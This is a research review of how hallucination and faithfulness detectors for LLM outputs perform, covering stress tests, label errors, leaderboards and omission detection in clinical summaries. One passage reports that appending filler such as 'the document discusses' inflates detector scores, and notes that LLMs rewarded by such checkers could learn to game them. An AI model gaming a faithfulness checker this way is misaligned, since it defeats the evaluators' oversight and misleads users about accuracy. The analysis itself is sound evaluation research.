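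A checker's accuracy can depend on how much of the source it is given. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran a small entailment model on 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, a test set whose false summaries were written by ChatGPT. The model received only the first 800 characters of each source, although half the sources were longer than 3,458 characters. Its AUROC was 0.567, barely better than guessing. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised this to 0.629, but doubling it again lowered it to 0.577 because the text exceeded the length the model could handle well. Dividing the source into chunks and checking each summary sentence against all of them, as SummaC does, gave 0.683 but required about 20 times as many runs of the model.

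Searching for relevant passages takes less work than reading the whole source, but a missed passage can make a true claim look false. A checker can confirm a claim from a single passage, but has to search the whole source to be sure that nothing supports it. In one example from Min and colleagues, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul* as unsupported. His own Wikipedia page did not mention it, but the page about *Românul* did.

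Most detectors return a score, which requires a threshold below which an output counts as unfaithful. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labeled examples. Users with new documents usually have no labels, so *MiniCheck* used the middle of each detector's range, normally 0.5. With this threshold, the trained version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 62.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 74.4% on its own benchmark. The fixed threshold may explain part of this drop, but the two benchmarks also contain different texts. When *MiniCheck* tuned the thresholds, the detectors' relative performance was much the same.

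The last choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose SummaC gives the three copied sentences 0.98 each and the faulty one 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes if the scores are averaged (0.74) but fails if the minimum is used (0.02). If there were 19 copied sentences instead of three, the average would be 0.93. Averages tend to hide isolated errors in long outputs. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that adding harmless sentences could raise many detectors' scores.

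The minimum has the opposite problem, because one mistake by the detector can give an accurate text a low score. In Faujdar and Kadvani's test, averaging ranked the summaries better, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.633 for the minimum, but the minimum had a slightly better F1 score for finding hallucinated summaries, 0.648 against 0.623. For a document in which any error is serious, the minimum is the safer choice if people can review the false alarms.

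### How well detectors performed in 2026

The most informative recent comparisons use RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six LLMs wrote from supplied material. The tasks were summarizing, answering questions and turning data into text, and annotators marked everything that contradicted the material or had no support in it. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six judges on 2,675 of these responses. One was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose LLM. The other five were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. Three of the judges had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors:

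| Judge | Bad responses missed | Good responses flagged | All responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% | 82.7% | $0.03 |
| jev (decision model) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% | 82.7% | $4.10 |

The annotators judged that 35% of the responses contained a hallucination. Relying on pplx instead would have given a rate of 26%, and relying on gpt-6-sol would have given 52%. The other three decision models had balanced accuracies of 64–76%.

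The difference would be larger for LLMs that make fewer errors. If only 5% of responses were bad and the judges' error rates stayed the same, gpt-6-sol would flag 32% of responses, and only about one in seven of those flags would be right. The decision model pplx would flag about 6%, and about half its flags would be right, but it would still miss almost a third of the bad responses. Which judge is better depends on whether someone can check the flagged responses.

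The judges' confidence was only a moderate guide to their mistakes. Averaged over five kinds of error, including faulty logic and ignored instructions, gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. Confidence was still useful for deciding which cases to send to a second model. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues used the best decision model for most cases and passed its least confident ones to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol, at a small fraction of its cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same test data, but the results were at most about half a point lower in a check with separate data.

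Combined results for all tasks can hide poor performance on summaries. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had an LLM read each source and response, and trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the LLM's internal activations. With four LLMs as readers, the AUROC was 0.879–0.894 on all of RAGTruth but 0.770–0.838 on summaries. MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.663 overall but 0.490–0.605 on the individual tasks, which is close to guessing. The combined AUROC can be higher than the AUROC on any single task because error rates differ between tasks, so a detector gains by giving lower scores to every response from an error-prone task. MiniCheck uses a different underlying model from the probes, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the method.

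Test sets with artificial errors may make detectors look better than they are. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could find errors in unfinished sentences, so that an LLM could avoid them while writing. The detector MiniCheck had an F1 score of 72.9 on summaries that an LLM had deliberately edited and 33.3 on RAGTruth summaries. Part of this difference probably comes from the share of bad examples, which was half in the edited set. A detector that Harary and colleagues trained for unfinished text scored higher on both, with 78.1 and 47.6. With this detector guiding it, a three-billion-parameter model wrote summaries as faithful as those of an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family.

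Detectors can even rank outputs in the wrong order. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small LLMs. The best was self-evaluation, with an AUROC of 0.688. Three others, including an LLM judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. These were answers to questions, not summaries, but the result is a reason to test any detector on a labeled sample of the texts it will check.

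### Leaderboards

Leaderboards use these methods to compare many models. Different leaderboards count different things, so percentages can't be compared across them.

Vectara, an AI company, has LLMs summarize a private collection of articles. Its own detection model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A rate of 5% would mean that one summary in 20 fell below the threshold, not that 5% of the claims were false, because a summary with five errors counts no more than a summary with one. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara employees helped write, reports that LLMs still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source, even when the source is provided to them.

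According to *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a guide by the software company DEV.co, Vectara's collection has more than 7,700 articles, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words. The guide gives May 2026 as the latest update, so the results don't cover models released since. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the results, because the articles are private and the free version of HHEM may behave differently from the commercial one.

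FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests more than summarizing. Each example contains a document, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. Several LLM judges assess the responses, and a model's score is its average over 860 public and 859 private examples. Keeping some examples private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test. The score measures successes, so higher is better, whereas a lower rate is better on Vectara's leaderboard.

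Google later made grounding one of four parts of a broader FACTS Leaderboard. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models got facts wrong about one time in three. That figure covers all four parts, so it does not measure how often models distort a document they are asked to summarize.

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announces LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they judge whether a passage supports a statement. The announcement lists results for Llama 3.1, Mistral 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck that was then in first place. A high rank indicates that a model is good at finding errors in other texts, but not that its own summaries are faithful.

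### Omissions

Apart from the recall half of QuestEval, all these scores are based on statements in the output, so like precision they don't measure omissions. This can greatly affect comparisons between systems. Min and colleagues estimated FActScores of roughly 40% for two LLMs of the same size, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. But Alpaca's biographies contained 17 claims on average and Vicuna's contained 46, which means about 7 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna. Declining to answer carries no penalty either, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests in the human evaluation.

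Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of declined requests along with the score. Vectara's leaderboard also reports an answer rate and the length of the summaries. Readers can use these figures to spot a system that scores well by writing very little, but not to tell whether the missing facts were important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. The biography has high factual precision, and a reader would have to know what the source contains to notice the gap.

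## Stress tests of the automatic faithfulness checkers

A detector can agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Summaries that copy their source closely are usually faithful, so a detector that measured only copying would do well on many test sets. To find such shortcuts with a stress test, the tester changes a summary or its source in a known way and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. The tester knows that direction in advance, so nobody has to label the new text. Baral's small edits to Quebec statutes were a test of this kind.

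### Inserted errors

Gabriel and colleagues gave an early account of the method in 2020. They list five conditions that a faithfulness measure should meet:

- Boundedness: scores lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- Robustness: the score responds to every common type of error.
- Generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
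- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments of faithfulness.

Researchers tested ten measures by inserting one, two or three errors into human-written summaries of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, and conversations. Some failed outright. On the BBC summaries, the score from the single-word version of ROUGE rose from 10.61 to 10.92 as they added errors that did not involve names, when it should have fallen.

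The test with inserted errors is better for ruling out bad measures than for confirming good ones. Many measures had a correlation close to −1 with the number of inserted errors, but this was calculated from only the average scores at three error levels, so any steady decline was enough. BERTScore's correlation on the BBC summaries was −1.00, although its score fell only from 83.53 to 83.21. On 500 model-written summaries that the researchers also annotated, the strongest correlation for any measure was −0.17. FEQA, a question-answering measure, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 when the inserted errors changed names in the BBC summaries, but its correlation with errors in the model-written summaries was 0.04. Measures that failed with inserted errors also failed on the model-written summaries.

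### Surface features and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace ran a wider set of tests on six later detectors: QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality) and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge.

To see how many cases a program could get right without checking any facts, they first trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from surface features, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source and how much shorter it is. They classed the fifth of cases with the least confident predictions as medium, and the rest as easy if the network was right and hard if it was wrong. A summary that copies the pharmacy notice but changes "20 mg" to "80 mg" would probably be hard, because almost all its words match.

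All six detectors did best on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the medium ones. The other four mostly maintained their performance on the medium cases but did poorly on the hard ones. The detectors seem to rely partly on the same shortcuts as the network, but faulty labels could also explain some of the drop. If annotators wrongly marked a closely copied summary as unfaithful, the network's prediction would differ from their label, the case would count as hard, and a detector that judged it correctly would be penalized.

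Ramprasad and Wallace next compared how the checkers scored corrections and harmless edits. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had an LLM edit summaries in eight ways that should not introduce errors, including paraphrasing, reordering sentences, swapping in synonyms and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. Only the judge consistently scored the corrected versions higher while keeping its scores fairly steady under the harmless edits. QuestEval's scores hardly changed when the errors were corrected. The other four detectors' scores often rose at least as much from adding the irrelevant sentence as from correcting the errors.

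Adding a faithful sentence can reasonably raise a summary's score, because it raises the summary's precision. Correcting the refund deadline in the faulty pharmacy summary would raise its precision from 5/6, or 0.83, to 1. Leaving the error in place and copying one more fact from the notice would raise it to 6/7, or 0.86. An accurate detector's score should therefore rise about seven times as much for the correction as for the addition.

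Adding a sentence with no content should not change a summary's score. To find phrases that might change it, the researchers looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each detector scored highest. They chose the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Appending these phrases raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1–0.15 on average, about as much as a factual correction. The increase was often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. On their own, with no summary, the phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. The phrases barely changed the judge's scores.

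In one example, which the researchers picked for its large effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding the assertion raised the score to 0.76, so the unsupported claim would pass a threshold of 0.5. The assertion scored 0.93 by itself, and the average of the two sentences' separate scores is 0.63, so averaging cannot explain the whole increase.

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

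The LLM judge did well in these tests, but LLM judges can rely on their own knowledge instead of the source. Tests on ordinary articles rarely reveal this, because claims supported by an accurate article are also true, so checking against either the article or prior knowledge usually gives the same verdict.

Ramprasad and Wallace used altered Wikipedia articles to test whether GPT-4o-mini scores summaries against the article or against outside knowledge. If an article places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, the checker should score a summary that says "Lyon" above one that says "Paris", even though Paris is correct. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of such cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries also shrank. A smaller gap can put a summary on the wrong side of a fixed threshold without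 changing which summary scores higher, so the 3% may understate the problem for users who rely on a threshold.

The closest repeat with newer models, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tests question answering. Thirteen LLMs marked answers as correct or incorrect according to a supplied reference answer, which the researchers then replaced with a wrong one. A random swap used any answer of the same type, so a question about a goalkeeper could get the name of someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable mistake, such as another goalkeeper. The researchers told the judges to follow the reference, so a judge that obeyed would lose no accuracy. The table gives the range of accuracy losses across four sets of questions for four of the judges.

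| Judge | Accuracy lost after random swaps (points) | Accuracy lost after plausible swaps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.1–48.7 | 8.4–22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 13.0–49.3 | 1.4–19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 1.9–13.8 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4–2.8 | 0–1.3 |

The judges' most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the new reference agreed with what the judge had learned, so the judges could do the task and went wrong only when the two conflicted. Accuracy fell more when the swapped-in name was famous, and less for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

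Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. A more direct instruction reduced its loss from random swaps on one set of questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps but raised its loss from random swaps on science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models still have the problem. This holds for model size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, but GPT-5 nearly avoided the problem. The 3% for GPT-4o-mini would probably be lower with a newer judge, although the two tests are not directly comparable because a judge of summaries reads a full article.

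Judges use the source they are given, even when it is the wrong one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that giving a judge a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. The same study found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the right source still found 98% of the errors it could find with the whole source. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2–5 percentage points.

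### Long documents

Most of the older detectors cannot process a long source in one piece. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. The study tested six detectors: both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and BARTScore, which scores a summary by how likely a language model is to generate it from the source.

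GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening it, adding an unrelated source sentence, and rewording it with negations. The table gives average scores for five of these edits on the court judgments, where scores changed most.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negations added |
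|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, basic | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval had the steadiest scores except on the negated summaries, where their scores fell by roughly half. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a weakness because they assume that the negated summaries mean the same as the originals, but many probably do not. An entailment model classified 54–68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers reply that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole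 keeps its meaning. But in the example they print, the edit changed a statement that certain programs learn from observations into one that they do not. If such changes are common, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were appropriate, and the weakness would lie in checkers whose scores hardly changed, such as AlignScore, whose average on the stories rose from 0.18 to 0.20.

Scores also depended on how much of the source a detector received. For each summary sentence, the researchers found the most similar source sentences and gave them to the detector, either alone or with one or two neighbors on each side. The best match determined the sentence's score. Going from no neighbors to two on each side raised AlignScore's average on the court judgments from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, but the trained version of SummaC's only from 0.33 to 0.34. MiniCheck reached 0.84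 when given the whole judgment. Because people wrote these summaries, the higher scores are probably more accurate.

Even when given the whole story, MiniCheck scored the human-written summaries of the science fiction stories at only 0.56 on average. A threshold that suits court judgments would therefore reject many good summaries of fiction.

Mujahid and colleagues also examined dense claims, which compress material from many parts of a document. They measured density as a claim's average embedding similarity to all source sentences. Denser claims got lower scores on the court judgments and, to a lesser extent, on the stories. On the computer science papers, many detectors gave them higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show whether the detectors were wrong about dense claims or whether the claims contained more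 errors.

Godbole and Jia (2025) use human labels in *Verify with Caution*, and their results suggest that detectors are biased against claims whose evidence is spread across a document. They ran the same large version of MiniCheck on whole documents and then on pieces of about 500 tokens. With the pieces, it accepted fewer of the supported claims but caught more of the unsupported ones. When a claim's wording came from more than one piece, over 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction were always below 5%.

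### Whether manipulated texts are a fair test

Ramprasad and Wallace argue that developers present these detectors as suitable for any source and summary, so even if the detectors were built for ordinary summaries, there is no clear boundary around what counts as ordinary. This is a fair criticism of the developers, but few ordinary summaries end with "the document discusses", so users still need to know whether the faults matter for real outputs.

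Godbole and Jia provide the best evidence that detectors use word overlap with the source as a shortcut, as the stress tests had suggested. They tested five detectors on unmanipulated outputs and sorted the claims by how many word pairs each shared with the source. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected too many supported claims that used new wording, which penalizes systems that paraphrase.

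Such faults can produce large errors in ordinary use. All five detectors had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72% on summaries of media interviews. But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of summaries containing an error, by almost 30 percentage points for one system, while two smaller versions of MiniCheck overestimated it.

The defense is also weak when someone optimizes for the score. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers use fact-checking models to reward LLMs during training. An LLM trained this way would tend to produce whatever raises the score, including filler if that works. Ramprasad and Wallace found their filler by looking at summaries that already scored well, and training could lead an LLM to it in much the same way.

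The defense is much stronger when the stress-test results are read as error rates. We shouldn't expect filler to raise scores by 0.1–0.15 in real use, or one source in every few to contradict the judge's prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues' random swaps produced references that no careful person would write, so a judge that rejects one may be responding to an obvious mistake. Belikova and Rykov note that artificial errors also reflect the procedure that made them. Stress tests can show that a fault exists, but measuring how often it matters requires real outputs with reliable human labels.

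### Errors in the human labels

Those labels contain many mistakes. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined DeFacto, a set of summaries with human judgments. An LLM suggested possible errors, and people reviewed them. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had marked as consistent with their sources, 128 contained an inconsistency. If a detector correctly flagged these summaries, each flag would be counted as a false alarm under the original labels.

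Labels can also be too strict. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, after discarding many statements that were too vague to check. Four LLMs judged each example. People reviewed a case when an LLM disagreed with the label and three further checks found no fault in its reasoning. Of the 344 cases they reviewed, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were too ambiguous to have a right answer, together about 16% of the collection. In the part drawn from CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the number of examples labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

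The corrections changed the ranking of the detectors. The large version of MiniCheck originally ranked second of nine models, with an F1 score (averaged over the two labels) of 73.4 against 72.7 for OpenAI's o1. With corrected labels and no ambiguous examples, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 81.2, which put MiniCheck fifth. However, people reviewed a label only when an LLM's verdict differed from it, so mistakes that the LLMs shared with the annotators remained. Seo and colleagues reduced this bias by leaving the four screening models out of the ranking, but other LLMs' judgments may still resemble those of the screening models more than MiniCheck's do.

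*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* found a similar effect with newer judges. Two adjudicators reviewed disputed labels in QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries. Under the new labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, widening Gemini's lead from 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

The size of that improvement is doubtful. Two of the paper's authors adjudicated the disputed cases, and they could see each LLM's verdict and explanation. If they could not agree, a five-way vote settled the case, and each LLM had one vote. The adjudicators did not review cases in which both LLMs agreed with the original label. The original labels were probably wrong in many of the disputed cases, but a fair estimate of the improvement would need reviewers who could not see the LLMs' answers and a sample of undisputed cases.

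Careful annotators can disagree even when they see the same error. Belikova and Rykov used a test set in which several people had marked the wrong words in each output. They scored one person's marks against the majority of the others, as they would a detector's. The F1 score was 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted. A detector that scores 0.3 on exact passages may therefore be about as good as a person.

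Some benchmark labels don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Many factuality tests automatically label an LLM's answer to a question as a hallucination if it differs from a short reference answer. But a true answer often includes details that the reference lacks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people judge whether 900 answers were factually correct and compared these judgments with automatic labels.

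GPT-5.4's agreement with human labels depended heavily on the instructions it was given as a judge. When told to flag anything that the reference did not support, it missed no real errors but wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers from one model. Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.02, hardly better than chance. When it was told to flag only contradictions and false statements, kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the stricter instruction more loosely, and its kappa barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. In a separate check, deleting the extra details from answers lowered the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions caused many of the false alarms.

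This mismatch matters less when the reference is the source itself, because a faithfulness test is supposed to flag unsupported additions. But it can return if testers use a human-written summary in place of the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge with only such a summary as its reference had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with no reference. Giving the judge the summary alongside the full article removed 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. This is probably because a short summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge that treats it as a complete reference will flag accurate details as errors.

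## Finding what the output leaves out

To find omissions in a summary, a checker has to start from the source, decide what the summary should have included, and then look for it. It can't start from the summary, as it could with a false date, because an omission leaves no passage to compare with the source. Much of the recent work concerns medical summaries, where a missing fact can affect treatment.

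### Why language models miss omissions

LLMs have trouble noticing omissions even when they don't have to judge which content matters. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 LLMs both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they retested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

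Fu and colleagues suspect that LLMs struggle to detect omissions because their attention mechanism works by looking up relevant parts of the input, and a missing line leaves nothing to look up. Placing a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. However, markers don't solve the problem, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

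These models were from 2025 or earlier, but later work found the same weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had LLMs review lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong entries and others with missing entries. A frontier model reliably found the wrong entries. On lists whose full contents were known, its detection rate for missing entries was no higher than its false alarm rate on complete lists. More capable models were more willing to suggest additions, but no better at finding the right ones.

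*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI-written clinical notes. A second round of checking upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The study also searched automatically for a better judge prompt, and the best one had the judge list the facts and check each individually. The judge then only has to decide whether the summary contains each fact, which is simpler than searching for a gap.

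### Importance and coverage

For each source fact, most omission detectors assess whether the summary should contain it (importance) and whether it does (coverage).

The first pharmacy summary, the one with the invented apology, leaves out facts 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If facts 2 and 8 are the important ones among the six, a detector must check both coverage and importance to report only those two. Checking coverage alone would make it report all six, including the month of sale, while checking importance alone would make it report the warning in fact 8 even for summaries that contained it.

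### Weights from human summaries

One way to measure importance is to see what people include when they summarize the same source. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes a scoring system based on this idea. Annotators divide several human-written summaries into content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause. The weight of a unit is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all six summaries of an industrial espionage case reported that an executive had left GM for VW, so this unit had a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, so that unit had a weight of 3.

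Suppose four people summarize the pharmacy notice. All four include facts 1 and 8, three include fact 2, two include fact 4, two include fact 9, and one includes fact 6. Their summaries contain 16 units, an average of four each. The best summary of four units would have a weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13. The AI summary has facts 1, 4 and 6, with a weight of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Its other two claims, fact 5 and the apology, appear in no human summary, so they add nothing. The score is 7/13, or 0.54. Replacing the apology with the warning in fact 8 would raise the score to 11/13, or 0.85.

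This is the modified pyramid score. The original version compares a summary with the best one containing the same number of units, so a summary that stated only fact 1 would score 4/4. Its modified score would be 4/13, or 0.31, so the modified version is much better for finding omissions. Nenkova and colleagues also found that the modified score distinguished better between systems and was less sensitive to annotation errors.

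The method requires several human summaries and a lot of annotation for each source. Lite²Pyramid, from *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021), keeps the human-labeled units but automates the check for whether a summary contains them. A related system, Lite³Pyramid, also automates the units, approximating them with short statements that a program extracts from the human summaries (*On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, 2024). Both still need a human summary, which people rarely have when they ask an AI system to write one.

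### Starting from the source

Without a human summary, the list of expected facts has to come from the source, as it does in the recall half of QuestEval. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three newer methods. Each lists the covered facts and the missing ones, then calculates coverage from the two lists.

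The fact-matching method splits the source and the output into atomic claims and discards source claims that have little relevance to the user's question. An LLM then judges which claims entail which others. A source claim counts as covered if a claim in the output entails it. The method also compares source claims with one another to merge duplicates, so comparing the ten facts in the pharmacy notice with a summary of five claims would take 190 judgments.

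The question-based method works much like QAGS, but its questions cover the source as well as the output. It needs fewer comparisons than fact matching because it compares only answers to the same question. In the third method, an LLM receives the user's question, the source and the output in a single prompt and returns both lists.

People checked 50 results from each method. The single prompt's lists were fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question-based method and 48% for fact matching. Dejl and colleagues think fact matching did worst because it judges pairs of claims without their context. The single prompt may have done well, despite the AbsenceBench results, because asking for the covered facts as well as the missing ones made the LLM go through the source fact by fact.

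The single prompt was less dependable in other tests. Its accuracy varied more with the choice of LLM, and on long sources it sometimes missed facts that the output had reworded. The methods' scores also differ too much to compare. The LLM gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.71 coverage by the question-based method and 0.83 by the single prompt, probably because the questions split the sources into more facts.

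All three methods use the user's question to decide which facts are relevant. A general summary has no such question, so detecting what it omits requires another way to decide which facts matter.

### Importance for a diagnosis

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) measures a fact's importance by its effect on a diagnosis. The method checks summaries of conversations in which patients describe their medical history. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation, marks those missing from the summary, and names up to ten conditions that could explain the symptoms. It then rates each fact's importance to this list as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

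A second score gives more weight to facts that are the only evidence for a diagnosis. A patient's fondness for iceberg lettuce usually doesn't matter, but it could be the only clue to a *Listeria* infection. GPT-4 groups facts that point to the same mechanism, and each fact in a group of n scores 1/n. If pain and swelling both suggest inflammation, each scores 0.5, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation if the summary left out one of them. The fondness for lettuce scores 1 because it is the only fact in its group.

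The penalty for each omitted fact f is the larger of its importance i and its highest uniqueness score u. The summary's total is

Σ max(i_f, u_f)

In one example, the summary for a woman with fatigue and dizziness left out five facts. Her low hemoglobin counted for 1, her slightly reduced heart function for 0.5, and three minor facts, including a trip to Vermont, for 0.1 each. The total was 1.8.

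Three doctors reviewed 330 facts. In 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4 about whether the summary omitted the fact, and in 89.3% they agreed about the fact's importance. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating and only had to change it if they disagreed. For summaries by GPT-4, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the number or weight of the omissions.

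### Limiting the share of missed omissions

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set a limit on the share of omissions that their detector misses, a share that MED-OMIT's total does not show for its own detector. GPT-5-mini rates the importance and coverage of every source sentence five times. The system averages the ratings and flags a sentence if its importance and lack of coverage both reach their thresholds.

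The system sets its thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 has labeled the omissions. It begins with thresholds of zero, which flag the entire source, and tests stricter pairs in a fixed order. It stops when there is no longer 95% confidence that the average share of missed omissions is at most 15%. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. The method needs at least 19 labeled documents, and using more reduces the number of flags.

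The importance and coverage thresholds have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues set only the importance threshold to meet the limit and then added a coverage threshold, the share of missed omissions rose to 19–50%, because the coverage threshold removed true omissions that had passed the first.

With joint thresholds, the system missed 2.0–10.4% of omissions on average across five datasets. However, it flagged 26–29% of the source sentences for review in the two datasets with the shortest documents, and 62–72% in the other three. For one hospital's discharge records, which averaged 359 sentences, a reader would have had to review 236. Because the limit applies to the average share of omissions missed, the system still missed at least one omission in 56–94% of long documents.

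In a small trial of whether the flags help clinicians, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. Without it, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, either the clinician or the system marked 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every correct flag, even those the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own highlights rose only to 60.3%, and that increase was not statistically significant. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, so the trial does not show that CARE improved the final summaries.

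### Learning importance from past summaries

MED-OMIT and CARE both use an LLM to judge importance each time they check a summary, which is expensive for a long medical record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead train a small model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. Their method has four steps:

1. Label past records. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, along with the clinician's summary of each stay. GPT-5-mini labeled 2.9 million sentences from the notes by whether the summary stated their content, reflected it indirectly or left it out.
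2. Train the model. It learns to predict whether a clinician's summary would state or reflect a given sentence, using the sentence's wording, its position and the rest of the record.
3. Rank a new record. The model scores every sentence in the notes, and the system keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones after removing duplicates.
4. Check coverage. An LLM compares these 100 sentences with the AI-written summary. Any sentence whose content the summary doesn't reflect becomes a candidate omission.

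Only the last step needs an LLM at the time of use, and the number of sentences it checks does not grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary cost $0.03–0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having an LLM score every sentence for importance.

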